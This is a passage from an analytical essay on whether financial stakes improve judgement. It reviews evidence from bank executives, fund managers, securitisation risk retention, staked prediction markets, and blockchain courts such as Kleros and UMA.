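The holdings may not have caused the losses. A bank that expanded fast during the housing boom would have raised the value of its chief executive's shares and then suffered most in the crash. Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for each bank's size and its share returns in 2006, but the boom lasted longer than a year. Nearly all these executives had a great deal at stake, so the study compares large holdings with very large ones and can't show how bankers with nothing to lose would have behaved.

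Shareholders also bear only part of a bank's possible losses, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes $93, which leaves $7 for shareholders, about the average in this sample. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $12, which loses $1 on average. If the gamble succeeds, the shareholders have $17, and if it fails they have nothing, so on average they end up with $8.50, a gain of $1.50. The bank's creditors, or the government if it insures the deposits, lose $2.50 on average. A chief executive with a large shareholding profits from such gambles too, although having most of one's wealth in a single bank is a reason for caution.

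Options could make the temptation worse, because they pay out when the share price rises and cost the holder nothing more when it collapses. However, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks did worse when their chief executives' options gained more from a volatile share price. Banks that paid large cash bonuses had lower returns in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers allowed for other differences between the banks.

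Bhagat and Bolton (2011) contrast this with the view that pay programmes led bankers to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. Much of the disagreement concerns money that executives took out before the crisis. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann estimated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Like the fund manager in Taleb and Sandis's model, an executive who has already collected the pay from several good years can lose everything left and still come out ahead. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's evidence on share sales covers only the last two years of that period. But the earlier sales don't explain why executives who supposedly knew the risks kept hundreds of millions of dollars in their own banks.

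### Fund managers who buy their own funds

The evidence on investment funds is more favourable to stakes. Since 2005, US fund managers have had to disclose roughly how much of their own money they have in the funds they run. *Portfolio Manager Ownership and Fund Performance* (Khorana, Servaes and Wedge, 2006) used early disclosures from 1,406 funds. Each extra 0.01% of a fund that its manager owned was associated with later returns about 0.03 percentage points higher, after adjusting for risk. According to CXO Advisory's *Better to Have a Fund Manager with an Ownership Stake?*, 43% of the managers owned part of their fund, and the average stake was $97,000, or 0.04% of the fund's assets. A stake of that size would correspond to about 0.12 percentage points of extra return.

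Managers might work harder when their own money is in a fund, but they might also buy into a fund because they know it is good. Khorana and colleagues found that managers owned more of funds that had already done well. They looked at ownership at only one point in time, so they couldn't see what happened when the same manager bought more.

Ibert (2019), in *What Do Mutual Fund Managers' Private Portfolios Tell Us About Their Skills?*, uses Swedish wealth-tax records that list everything 363 fund managers owned between 1999 and 2007. Most had put nothing into their own funds. Those who had invested later did better than the rest. An extra $66,000 or so invested was associated with a 0.08 higher information ratio, which measures how far and how steadily a fund beats its benchmark. No regulator required managers to invest, and clients couldn't see whether they had, so managers had little reason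 to do it for show. Ibert thinks they knew how good they were and invested accordingly, but says the data can't establish causation.

Ibert also found a flaw in the usual measure of ownership, which is the manager's investment divided by the size of the fund. A $100,000 investment is 1% of a $10 million fund, but only 0.1% if the fund grows to $100 million. Funds also tend to earn lower returns as they grow, because good investments run out. Ownership and returns therefore fall together even if the manager's stake has no effect on returns. When Ibert simulated funds of this kind and gave the managers investments at random, ownership still appeared to predict returns.

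Martin and Sonnenburg (2015), in *Managerial Ownership Changes and Mutual Fund Performance*, tried to separate incentive from selection by following US funds from 2005 to 2011. When a manager's share of a fund rose by one standard deviation, or about 2.9% of the fund, its risk-adjusted return the next year rose by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points. They also tested for Ibert's trap by assuming that every manager had invested the same dollar amount, so that only the size of the fund varied. The relationship disappeared, which suggests that the managers' actual investments mattered.

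Some fund companies had begun to require their managers to invest in the funds they ran. Martin and Sonnenburg found that these required increases went with returns 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than other increases of the same size. That is hard to explain if managers buy only when they expect good returns, because forced purchases should then predict little. Those managers also traded more and held less cash, which looks like extra effort.

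But Martin and Sonnenburg had to guess which companies had such a rule. They assumed a company had adopted one if all its managers owned shares in their funds and at least one had owned none the year before. In a company with two funds, a single manager's decision to buy would look like a new rule, so some of the "required" purchases may have been voluntary.

Governments have since provided better material for research. From 2021, India required key employees of fund companies to take at least 20% of their pay in units of the funds they work on, and to keep them for three years (Deccan Herald, *The need to have skin in the game*). In March 2025, the regulator replaced this rule with a sliding scale that exempts people earning less than 2.5 million rupees a year, or about $29,000 (Modak, 2025, *'Skin in the game' rules for mutual funds*). Researchers could compare employees just above and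 just below that line, who are probably alike in other ways, but this would work only if those employees have enough say over investments to affect returns.

China has gone further, with draft rules that would make fund managers invest alongside their clients and wait for at least 40% of their performance pay (Caixin Global, *China's Mutual Fund Industry Faces Overhaul After a Banner 2025*, 2026). The final version, released in April 2026, changed little, according to Caixin Global's *China Ties Fund Pay to Long-Term Returns in Industry Overhaul* (2026). Because the rule covers the whole industry at once, managers can't choose whether to take part, but there are also no managers outside the rule to compare them with.

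An experiment could measure the effect on willing and unwilling people separately. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* shows how with a design called "Mandates versus Choice". Suppose a fund company randomly divides 300 new managers into three groups of 100. It bars one group from investing in their own funds, requires another to invest, and lets the third choose, and half of the third group invest.

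| Group | Average return |
|---|---|
| Barred from investing | 5.0% |
| Free to choose | 5.6% |
| Required to invest | 5.8% |

Because the company assigned the groups at random, about half the managers in each would have invested if given the choice. The managers who could choose earned 0.6 points more on average than those who were barred. The half who invested produced all of that gain, so owning part of the fund raised their returns by 1.2 points. Requiring everyone to invest added another 0.2 points, all from the half who would have declined, so ownership raised their returns by 0.4 points. In this example ownership helps both halves, but a company that studied only volunteers would expect three times the gain it would get from requiring reluctant managers to invest. The calculation assumes that being forced to invest has the same effect on a manager as choosing to.

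*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) applies the design to repayment plans and measures how much money borrowers who declined a plan would have saved with one. So the people who volunteer for something may not be the only ones it would help. The cooperative could run the same experiment with stakes on judgements to learn whether to require deposits or only allow them.

### Lenders who keep part of the risk

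Before 2008, many US lenders sold their mortgages soon after making them. Firms pooled these loans and sold investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments. A lender that had sold a loan lost nothing if the borrower later stopped paying. The Philadelphia Fed's *Skin in the Game in the CMBS Market* gives two reasons for making issuers keep part of what they sell. The requirement gives issuers more incentive to check the loans, and it shows investors that the issuers will also lose money if the loans go bad.

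For securities backed by mortgages on commercial property, a US rule has required sponsors to keep at least 5% of each deal since December 2016. They can keep 5% of every security, which gives them a twentieth of any loss. Or they can keep the securities that absorb losses before all the others do. The two are very different stakes. In a $100 million deal, ignoring the discount at which the riskiest securities sell, the holder would lose:

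| Total loss on the loans | Holder of 5% of every security | Holder of the first-loss 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $1 million |
| $5 million | $250,000 | $5 million |
| $20 million | $1 million | $5 million |

The first-loss holder has much more reason to prevent small losses. Once losses pass $5 million, though, that holder has nothing left to lose.

Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, compared loans in deals subject to the rule with loans in exempt deals, before and after the rule took effect. The 49,319 exempt loans were in securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies backed by the US government that already bore the risk, so the rule changed nothing for those loans. Relative to them, interest rates on the 12,836 loans subject to the rule rose by 0.47 percentage points. Lenders also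 reduced the amount they lent against each building by 3.6% of its value, and borrowers' income covered their payments by a wider margin.

Lenders can make a loan safer by lending less against a building, but that takes no better judgement of the building or the borrower. Loans under the rule also got into trouble less often than exempt loans with similar recorded features, which is stronger evidence of better judgement. However, Furfine could follow the new deals for less than two years, and commercial mortgages often run for ten. Borrowers also paid for the extra safety through a higher rate, which adds $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan.

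The exempt loans were nearly all for apartment buildings, while the others also covered offices, shops and hotels. Furfine therefore repeated the comparison using only loans for apartment buildings and again found higher rates and smaller loans relative to the property's value. Lenders also seem to have rushed loans into deals just before the deadline, so the loans sold before and after it may have differed for reasons other than more careful lending.

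Making a stake compulsory can also remove information. When retention was voluntary, a sponsor that kept an unusually large slice gave investors a reason to trust the loans. *Risk Retention and Information in the Face of Regulation* (Flynn, Ghent and Tchistyi, 2019) cites earlier work finding that, before the crisis, home-loan deals with a thicker first-loss slice had fewer late payments. The researchers then examined 206 commercial deals sold under the new rule. In every deal for which they could find the figures, the issuer had kept the legal minimum, so investors could no longer use the size of the slice to tell good deals from bad.

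Issuers could still choose which kind of slice to keep. Investors accepted yields 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points lower on deals with a first-loss slice, compared with an average margin of about 1.3 points over the benchmark rate. Flynn and colleagues take this as a sign that issuers with better loans choose this riskier slice. But in this market the issuers always sold that slice to a specialist investor, who had to keep it for at least five years. Such investors can refuse individual loans before the deal goes ahead, so part of the benefit may have come from these investors judging the loans more carefully.

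Holders could also shed their stakes easily before the crisis. *Does skin-in-the-game affect security performance?* (Ashcraft, Gooriah and Kermani, 2019) describes how holders of first-loss slices in commercial deals passed them on by repackaging them into new securities, without other investors being able to tell. According to Flynn and colleagues, Ashcraft's team found that the safer securities in those deals then performed worse on average.

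The best evidence on effort comes from Europe, where banks usually keep managing loans after selling them and so can choose how closely to watch each one. In *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior*, Hibbeln and Osterkamp (2020) followed 2.4 million home loans in 156 deals. They included only banks that had sold some deals with a retained stake and others without, so they could compare how the same bank treated similar loans at the same time.

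Banks that had kept a stake in a loan were about three times as likely to update the borrower's credit rating or revalue the property. Those loans were 58% less likely to fall into serious arrears, and those that did were more likely to recover. Losses were about €112 lower per loan per year. As in the experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, the stake seems to have helped with work where diligence improves results, such as checking records and chasing late payments.

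Hibbeln and Osterkamp found no sign in the recorded features of the loans that banks had put their worst loans into the deals where they kept nothing. European law forbids this, and regulators can check a bank's files for it much more easily than they can tell how hard the bank is working. But few deals had a retained stake before European rules began to require one in 2011, so the loans in the two kinds of deal may still differ because of when the deals were made, in ways that the records don't capture.

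Lenders sometimes watch borrowers closely even when they have very little at stake. UCLA Anderson Review reports on a study by Sheila Jiang, Shohini Kundu and Douglas Xu that found this among banks that keep only small parts of the loans they arrange for companies. The researchers suggest that these banks keep watching because they can profit from renegotiating the loans later.

A large stake can also lead its owner to protect it at other people's expense. Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues (2025), in *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?*, studied a market of more than $100 billion in securities backed by commercial property loans, where sponsors keep all the riskiest slices, far more than the law requires. If too many loans go bad, these deals divert cash from the sponsor to the other investors. Broxterman and colleagues found that sponsors who also managed the loans handled troubled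 ones in ways that made the diversion less likely. Sponsors also bought bad loans back at full price, which moved the losses onto their own books.

Buying loans back protects investors for as long as the sponsor can afford it. It also hides how the loans are doing, and Broxterman and colleagues worry about what would happen if many went bad at once. The car dealers in Pierce's experiment may have responded to the threat of a loss in a similar way, by trying to improve the measure rather than their sales.

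### Writers who own the shares they discuss

Amateurs who publish analyses of companies on the website Seeking Alpha must disclose whether they have a position in the shares they write about. They profit from a price rise if they own the shares, or from a fall if they have bet against them (a short position). In *Skin in the game*, Campbell, DeAngelis and Moon (2019) examined 104,952 articles from 2006 to 2015, 27% of which disclosed a position.

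Over the two days from publication, share prices rose by about 0.4% when the author owned the shares and fell by 1.2% when the author had a short position. These figures are adjusted for the article's tone, length and content and for other news at the time. The reaction was stronger the first time an author disclosed a position. Readers responded more strongly when authors wrote against their own interests, for example when an owner criticised the company.

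These price movements show what readers believed, which may differ from what was true. If readers trust authors who own the shares and buy after reading their articles, the price rises whether or not the company is any good. An author with $50,000 in the shares gains $200 from a 0.4% rise and can sell before anyone learns whether the article was right. Authors with a stake therefore profit from persuading readers as well as from being right, much as a solar installer profits from a persuasive comment to the cooperative's board. Seeking Alpha cannot check what authors own, so some could also lie about their positions.

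If authors had been misleading readers on a large scale, prices should have moved back once the truth came out, but Campbell and colleagues found no reversal. After articles by authors with short positions, prices kept falling over the next 60 days, which is some evidence that those authors were right. But authors choose when to write, so bad news could have prompted both the article and the fall. Campbell and colleagues tried to exclude such cases, for example by looking only at articles published early in the day, which are unlikely to be about that day's news because of the site's editing process. They acknowledge that they can't rule out such cases entirely.

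In the cited laboratory studies, participants trusted analysts less when the analysts owned the shares. Research on professional analysts is mixed. Investors seemed to find owners' buy or sell recommendations more informative, but owners' price targets appeared too high. Only 2.6% of the professional reports disclosed that the analyst owned shares, so those analysts may be unusual.

*Monetary Incentive and Stock Opinions on Social Media* (Chen, Hu and Huang, 2019) found that when amateur analysts could earn money for their articles, they wrote more, covered a wider range of companies and attracted more interest, but their recommendations became neither better nor worse. Unlike a stake in the outcome, pay for writing gives an author a reason to publish more but little reason to be right. A group that wants more comments could pay for them, but it shouldn't expect the average comment to be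 more accurate.

### Backers and expert judges

On Kickstarter, the largest crowdfunding site, people pledge their own money to a project and pay only if it reaches its funding target. They usually receive a reward, such as a ticket to a show, but no share of any profit. For *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016), Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda asked a panel of theatre experts to judge proposals for plays that had sought money on the site, and compared the panel's choices with the crowd's.

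The crowd and the experts agreed to a significant extent. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a play that the experts would have turned down. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in outcomes between plays that only the crowd chose and plays that both groups chose. The crowd therefore seems to have spotted some good projects that a panel would have missed.

The cooperative can learn little about stakes from this, however, because the backers differed from the experts in more than having paid. There were many more of them, some were probably friends of the people asking for money, and others were buying a ticket to a play they wanted to see. People who buy tickets are a good guide to what audiences like, whether or not they have any special insight into theatre. To find out whether paying improved the crowd's choices, researchers would have to ask a similar crowd to pick plays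 without spending anything.

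## Field data on real-money and play-money forecasting

Prediction markets are a better test than crowdfunded plays of whether paying improves a crowd's judgement. Some use real money, while others use play money, points that people can win and lose but can't exchange for cash.

### The same football games, with and without cash

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared TradeSports, a website that took cash, with NewsFutures, which used play money, on 208 American football games. NewsFutures gave new members a small amount of play money and topped it up if they ran low, so they could lose nothing of value. The richest members could bid for a few monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. A typical game attracted about 100 traders on NewsFutures and $7,530 of bets on TradeSports.

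The researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on the day of the game. Their results give a Brier score of 0.438 for both markets (always saying 50% would score 0.5). They also entered the prices in a contest in which 1,947 people gave probabilities for the same games. NewsFutures finished the season in 6th place and TradeSports in 8th. The plain average of the contestants' forecasts scored 0.453, so both markets beat a simple poll, as the Good Judgment Project's markets did later.

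Emile Servan-Schreiber had a reason to want this result because he co-founded NewsFutures. But according to his *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers had bet a bottle of Californian wine on the cash market, and honoured the bet when he lost.

Real money had little room to improve football forecasts. The two sites' prices differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points, so even if one site had been closer to the truth in every game, its average error would have been only 3.4 points smaller. Newspapers and bookmakers had already studied every team, so traders on either site could start from a good estimate without doing any work. The researchers doubt that both sites simply copied the bookmakers, since their prices differed.

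### Events with no bookmaker

E. S. Rosenbloom and William Notz tested a wider range of events in 2006. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) reports that Rosenbloom and Notz found no significant difference in accuracy between cash and play-money markets for baseball, basketball and hockey. The cash market was significantly more accurate about whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall that day. It also did better on a small mixed group of events that included tennis, golf and politics.

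Rosenbloom and Notz offer two possible explanations, both of which concern who trades rather than how much effort traders make. The first is that anyone can look up the odds on a team game, whereas the people who know most about other subjects trade where they can profit from their knowledge. The second is that losing traders in real-money markets run out of cash and leave, while those on play-money sites stay.

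Gruca and colleagues compared real-money and play-money forecasts of how much 19 films would earn in their first four weeks. The real-money forecasts came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run research exchange, and the play-money forecasts came from the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a game with more than a million registered players. The average error was 41% for real money and 31% for play money. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is weak evidence that play money was better, but the real-money market had no large advantage.

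Cash markets can fail. The night before *Tears of the Sun* opened in 2003, Iowa traders put the chance that it would take more than $60 million at 87%. It took $41 million. Anyone who had expected that could have bought a contract paying $1 for about three cents, but nobody with enough money and the right information did. Only people with a university connection could trade, and in nine of the 19 markets every trader was a business student whose first $5 or $10 came from the organisers, so the markets didn't test how many of these traders would forecast with their own money at risk.

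Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010), in *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, analysed 44,169 trades on iPredict, a website that offered both kinds of contract. Using one website removed differences between sites, a problem in the other comparisons. Play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate across all trades, but real money was significantly more accurate when they compared only contracts on the same events.

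That reversal is a reason to distrust any comparison between sites whose questions differ. The second result is the best evidence here that cash improves a market, because differences in software or contract wording can't easily explain it. But the people who knew most about an event may have chosen to trade it for cash and ignored the play-money version, which would again be a selection effect.

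### Manifold's two currencies

Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi tested manipulation on Manifold, a website whose usual currency, mana, could be converted into charity donations. During their main experiment, 100 mana bought a $1 donation. In April 2024, Manifold announced that it would cut this rate by a factor of ten, but gave users a short time to donate at the old one. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the number of donations to the users' favourite charity fund rose more than a hundredfold over the next week. These traders evidently cared what their mana could buy, even though they couldn't keep the money.

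In September 2024 Manifold announced a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, less a 5% fee. Sweepcash markets had the same interface and pricing formula as the play-money mana markets, so comparing the two could have been a good test of whether real money improves accuracy. But Manifold closed the Sweepcash markets in February 2025, when only 35 of the 110 that Rasooly and Rozzi followed had settled.

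They ran their own test of how well traders resist a misleading price, pushing Sweepcash prices up or down by four points. In markets where somebody had traded in the previous day, other traders undid about 43% of the change, compared with 51% in similar mana markets. If the chance of real profit made people quicker to spot a wrong price, the Sweepcash figure should have been higher. But the difference could easily be chance with so few markets, and the pushes were slightly smaller than the five points used with mana.

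### Why points may be enough

People also forecast for reasons other than money. One of Manifold's most successful traders called doing well there "somewhat of a badge of honour" and also mentioned the donations. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters likewise competed for rank.

Play money may also give more influence to better forecasters. Under a common assumption about how people treat risk, a market price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) attributes this result to Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz. Suppose Ruth has $100 and thinks there is an 80% chance that the electricity bill will fall, while Omar has $900 and thinks the chance is 50%. The price will be 53%. If Omar inherited his money, his greater influence on the price does not reflect any skill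 at forecasting.

On a play-money site that starts everyone with the same number of points, Ruth and Omar would differ in wealth only because of their earlier bets. If Ruth had built up 900 points and Omar had lost all but 100, the price would be 77%. Some NewsFutures traders had accumulated 20,000 times what they started with. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that cash gives people more reason to search for information, while play money weights their opinions better, and that these two advantages cancelled out in the football forecasts.

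If the argument about weighting is right, a play-money market should improve as good forecasters grow rich. Gruca and colleagues tested this on the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts of how 568 films would open between 1999 and 2002. The average error fell from 37% in the first year to 30% in the second, then rose to 33% in the third and 36% in the last. They think newcomers diluted the influence of the successful traders, since membership roughly tripled between 1999 and 2003. Traders' fortunes also depend a lot on luck. In the Good Judgment Project's play-money markets, a trader's rank in one season only weakly predicted their rank in the next. Some sites also sell their points. Manifold users could buy mana with dollars, so a rich newcomer could have had as much influence there as in a cash market.

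Play-money forecasts may be least accurate when people enjoy giving a particular answer. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that play-money markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. If a friend says they will run a marathon by June, betting play money on them is an easy way to encourage them. Caplan would expect friends to bet more soberly with a real stake, and the study calls for a repeat with real money.

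### Polymarket and Kalshi

Two American companies, Polymarket and Kalshi, now run cash markets much larger than any in these studies. By 2026 people were trading billions of dollars on them every month, according to an article in Asterisk (2026) by the person who set up Google's current internal prediction market. About 90% of the money traded on Kalshi is on sport, and more than 80% of the money traded on Polymarket is on sport, elections or cryptocurrency prices.

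Their prices are well calibrated. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, compares them with Hypermind, a play-money market that Servan-Schreiber has run since 2014. Hypermind gives its best traders a few thousand euros a year in prizes. The analysis takes each market's price halfway through its life:

| | Hypermind (play money) | Polymarket (cash) | Kalshi (cash) |
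|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between price and how often events happened | 1.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Brier score, each site's own mix of topics | 0.238 | 0.330 | 0.398 |
| Brier score, adjusted to Hypermind's mix of topics | 0.238 | 0.310 | 0.302 |

The result in the first row doesn't require much skill. Nearly nine in ten of the Kalshi markets had a price between 45% and 50%, and many of these were short-term bets designed to have nearly even odds.

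Servan-Schreiber, though an interested party, claims only that the Brier scores for Hypermind, Polymarket and Kalshi are in the same range, even where the play-money scores appear clearly better. The cash scores come from 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets on subjects that other forecasting sites also covered, while Hypermind mostly asked different questions in different years.

The scoring may also favour Hypermind, because about four in ten of its markets had three or more possible outcomes and the comparison scores each outcome separately. A forecaster who knows nothing gets an average score of 0.18 by giving each of ten candidates a 10% chance, but 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. Hypermind's yes-or-no markets scored well on their own, at 0.249, but that figure is an average over the whole time they were open, including the final days, when the answer is often obvious.

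Servan-Schreiber adds in a newspaper column that Hypermind beat two other cash markets, PredictIt and Betfair, by 16% and 17% on four political contests in 2016 and 2017. Four contests are a very small sample, particularly when two of them were surprises as large as Brexit and Donald Trump's election.

### Cash markets against unpaid forecasters

The fairest comparisons use the same questions at the same time, and their results conflict. Good Judgment, a competitor of Polymarket, compared daily forecasts from both, but they covered only 25 central-bank meetings. Forecasts change little from one day to the next, so the real sample size is closer to 25 than to the number of daily forecasts. When each meeting counts once, Good Judgment's forecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket scored 0.126.

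Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi found the opposite in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* They ran a cash market on world politics in 2023 and 2024, with about 300 traders at a time. They compared its prices on roughly 25 questions with forecasts from Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, two websites where people state probabilities without staking anything. The market scored 0.092 and the websites 0.146.

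Nearly nine-tenths of that gap comes from six forecasts of who would win Argentina's presidential election. The market gave the winner, Javier Milei, a better chance than the websites did. Without those six forecasts, the scores are about 0.036 and 0.043. Strijbis and colleagues say that their sample is too small for strong conclusions and that some questions didn't match exactly.

Their traders also weren't risking their own savings. Each received €10 at the start of each round and kept the final balance, which was €11 or €12 on average and €198 for the most successful trader. Strijbis and colleagues think the lack of such rewards may be one reason the Good Judgment Project's markets did worse than its best polls. That may be right, but a chance to win €198 is a prize, so it doesn't show what the fear of losing would add.

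### More money, more accuracy?

If stakes improve judgement, markets with more money in them should be more accurate. An article in Asterisk tested this on Polymarket and Kalshi markets from January 2024 to March 2026. Higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Shorter markets showed no significant relationship. Among the markets that the author judged useful to the public, accuracy improved until early 2025 and then stopped improving.

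*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* finds that the play-money markets with the most trading on Manifold were no more accurate than medium-sized ones, and were less accurate for most of the time they were open. The busiest markets may simply be about events that are hard to predict, such as elections and the football World Cup.

Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret. People bet most on the events that newspapers cover most, so traders in a large market have more to read as well as more to win. Volume can also rise without adding any information, either because a few people bet thousands of dollars each, as Asterisk's author suspects, or because of wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy.

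Small markets can forecast badly. In 2021 Kalshi offered weekly questions on Covid-19, which attracted about $8,000 each. One was whether German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the market price implied a 3% chance, and cases then passed the threshold. One miss doesn't prove that the traders were careless, but $8,000 is far more than the cooperative could expect its members to bet on an electricity bill.

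The Asterisk article doesn't compare these markets with Manifold or Metaculus because too few of their questions overlapped. Its author has worked for Metaculus and now runs a company that makes AI forecasters, so isn't neutral either. Still, the article concludes only that large cash markets may be more accurate than the alternatives, and that the companies running them haven't demonstrated it.

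### Unlikely events

Racetrack bettors tend to pay too much for horses with little chance of winning, which economists call long-shot bias. Cash gives people a reason to correct such prices, but often a weak one. For example, a contract that pays $1 if a war breaks out within a year might cost 5 cents when the real chance is 2%. Betting against it takes 95 cents and returns 98 cents on average, a profit of about 3%. A savings account that pays 5% would earn more with less risk.

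Most questions in the market that Strijbis and colleagues ran concerned unlikely events, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and on average the market overestimated their chances by around ten percentage points. It used Hanson's market maker, which makes it increasingly expensive to push a price towards zero. Someone with €10 can't push a price very far, so prices may stay too high even when most traders know they are too high.

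Play money has a similar problem. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* finds that prices on the site were about eight percentage points too high early in a market's life and one point too high just before the end. A board that sees a 10% price on a distant disaster should probably assume the true probability is somewhat lower, whether the market uses real or play money.

### Traders who know the answer, or change it

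The surest way to profit from a stake is to know the answer already. Servan-Schreiber's column mentions suspected insider trading on military operations among the recent scandals around Kalshi and Polymarket. In June 2025, when American bombers were already on their way, prediction markets gave a 58% chance that the United States would strike Iran that week, while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. We can't tell from the price alone whether the traders read the public signs better than the experts did or somebody knew about the strike in advance.

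Insiders make a price more accurate, which is why some economists welcome them, but they profit at the expense of the other traders. If the cooperative's treasurer has seen a draft of next year's electricity contract, members who suspect this will stop betting, for the reason Milgrom and Stokey gave. The market will then reflect only what the treasurer knows, which the board could have learned for free by asking.

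The problem is worse when a trader can change the result. The same column refers to manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. Someone who bets on tomorrow's temperature has a reason to interfere with the thermometer, and someone who bets on what a newspaper will report has a reason to put pressure on the reporter. People are unlikely to threaten a journalist for a few hundred points, but they do cheat for rank and small prizes, so Servan-Schreiber goes too far in calling forecasting with almost no money immune to such fraud.

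### Numerai's staked predictions

Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, uses stakes to decide how much each forecast counts. It gives outsiders free data about shares, with the companies' identities hidden, and they build statistical models to predict which shares will do better than others. They can stake the fund's own digital token on their predictions. The stake grows if the predictions do well, and Numerai destroys part of it if they do badly. The fund trades on a combination of the predictions, weighting each by the size of its stake.

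Suppose three people score the same share from 0 (likely to do badly) to 1 (likely to do well). Ruth says 0.9 and stakes 1,000 tokens, Omar says 0.4 and stakes 100, and a third person says 0.3 and stakes nothing. The plain average is 0.53, but the stake-weighted average is 0.85. The third person has no influence on the weighted average, so staking determines whose scores count as well as how much they count.

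This helps if people who are willing to stake more have better models. They have good evidence for deciding how much to stake, because they can test a model on past data and watch how its predictions perform before staking anything. The bettors in Atanasov's research, who often misjudged when to bet more, had much less evidence. But a large stake may also come from someone who is rich, bought tokens when they were cheap, or expects the token's price to rise.

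The fund's profits don't show whether stakes help, because they also depend on how it turns predictions into trades and on that year's market conditions. A better test would combine the same set of predictions in three ways, weighting them equally, by stake, and by past accuracy. Comparing the first two would show whether stakes carry useful information. Weighting by past accuracy matters more to a group deciding whether to ask for deposits, because the Good Judgment Project got good results that way without requiring forecasters to stake money.

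## Field data on blockchain courts and oracles

A Numerai stake grows or shrinks depending on share prices, which anyone can look up. When a dispute can't be settled by looking up a figure, other blockchain systems let a majority of stakers decide who was right. Two of these systems have years of records. Kleros, a court on the Ethereum blockchain, has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. UMA, an oracle that rules on contested bets at Polymarket, has held more than 3,000 votes.

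### A Kleros case, step by step

Suppose the cooperative has put the roofer's $6,000 into an Ethereum program that will pay out according to Kleros's ruling. If the cooperative and the roofer disagree about the work, one side files a dispute and pays the court's fee. Jurors typically choose between two answers. George writes in *Voting and Incentive Systems in Kleros Cases with Numeric Outcomes* that they have mostly decided questions such as whether an entry belongs on a list or whether an insurance policy should pay.

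Kleros draws its jurors from people who have staked its token, PNK, in the branch of the court that hears such cases. Schuh, whose court would compete with Kleros, explains that a program picks them at random with odds proportional to their stakes, so a large holder can fill several seats. Jurors vote in secret, then reveal their votes, and the answer with the most votes wins. Those who chose it share the fee and the deposits of those who didn't.

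PNK holders vote on the court's settings, so this example uses round numbers. Three jurors each deposit $20, and the total fee is $30. If all three agree, each earns $10. If they split two to one, the two in the majority earn $25 each and the third loses $20.

The losing side can then pay for an appeal to seven jurors, and after that to 15. A juror who expects an appeal has a reason to resist a mistaken majority, which George calls the "lone voice of reason" effect. Suppose one juror used to be a roofer, sees a serious fault in the photographs, and expects the other two to approve the work. If she votes with them, she earns $10 if the ruling stands and loses $20 if an appeal overturns it. If she dissents, she loses $20 if the ruling stands but earns $70 if it is overturned, because she collects the whole fee and both of the other deposits. Dissent pays better if she thinks the chance of a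 reversal is more than one in four. Appeals can therefore protect a juror who knows more than the others, but only if the cooperative pays for one and the larger panel also notices the fault.

Kleros works less well when jurors have more than two answers to choose from. Suppose seven jurors can award the roofer 100%, 70%, 50% or none of the money. Two choose 70%, two choose 50% and three choose none, so the roofer gets nothing, although four of the seven thought the work was worth at least half. George warns that jurors may vote to award nothing because that answer stands out and they expect it to win. Using the median vote instead would give the roofer 50%. Every Kleros case also offers the answer "Refuse to Arbitrate", but jurors choose it only in exceptional circumstances.

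A thousand disputes in about seven years is roughly three a week. The total doesn't show how often jurors agreed, how often appeals reversed their rulings or how often they were right. Because Kleros pays jurors to agree, even a high rate of agreement would be hard to interpret.

### A Polymarket bet, step by step

UMA tries to avoid votes. Its system is "optimistic", meaning that it accepts an answer unless somebody pays to object.

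For example, in early December 2026 Polymarket still had a market open on whether wallets linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's unidentified creator, would show certain activity by the end of the year. The rules relied on Arkham, a data firm, to identify Nakamoto's wallets. Someone proposed that the answer was yes. Polymarket requires a proposer to post a bond, typically $750, and gives everyone two hours to object. If nobody does, the answer stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.

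In this case somebody objected, which requires a bond of the same size. A first challenge only starts a new round, so somebody proposed yes again, and somebody challenged that too. The market then entered its last stage, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. Polymarket gives people 24 to 48 hours to argue and post evidence in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service, before UMA's token holders vote. The token holders have 24 hours to submit scrambled votes and another 24 to reveal them.

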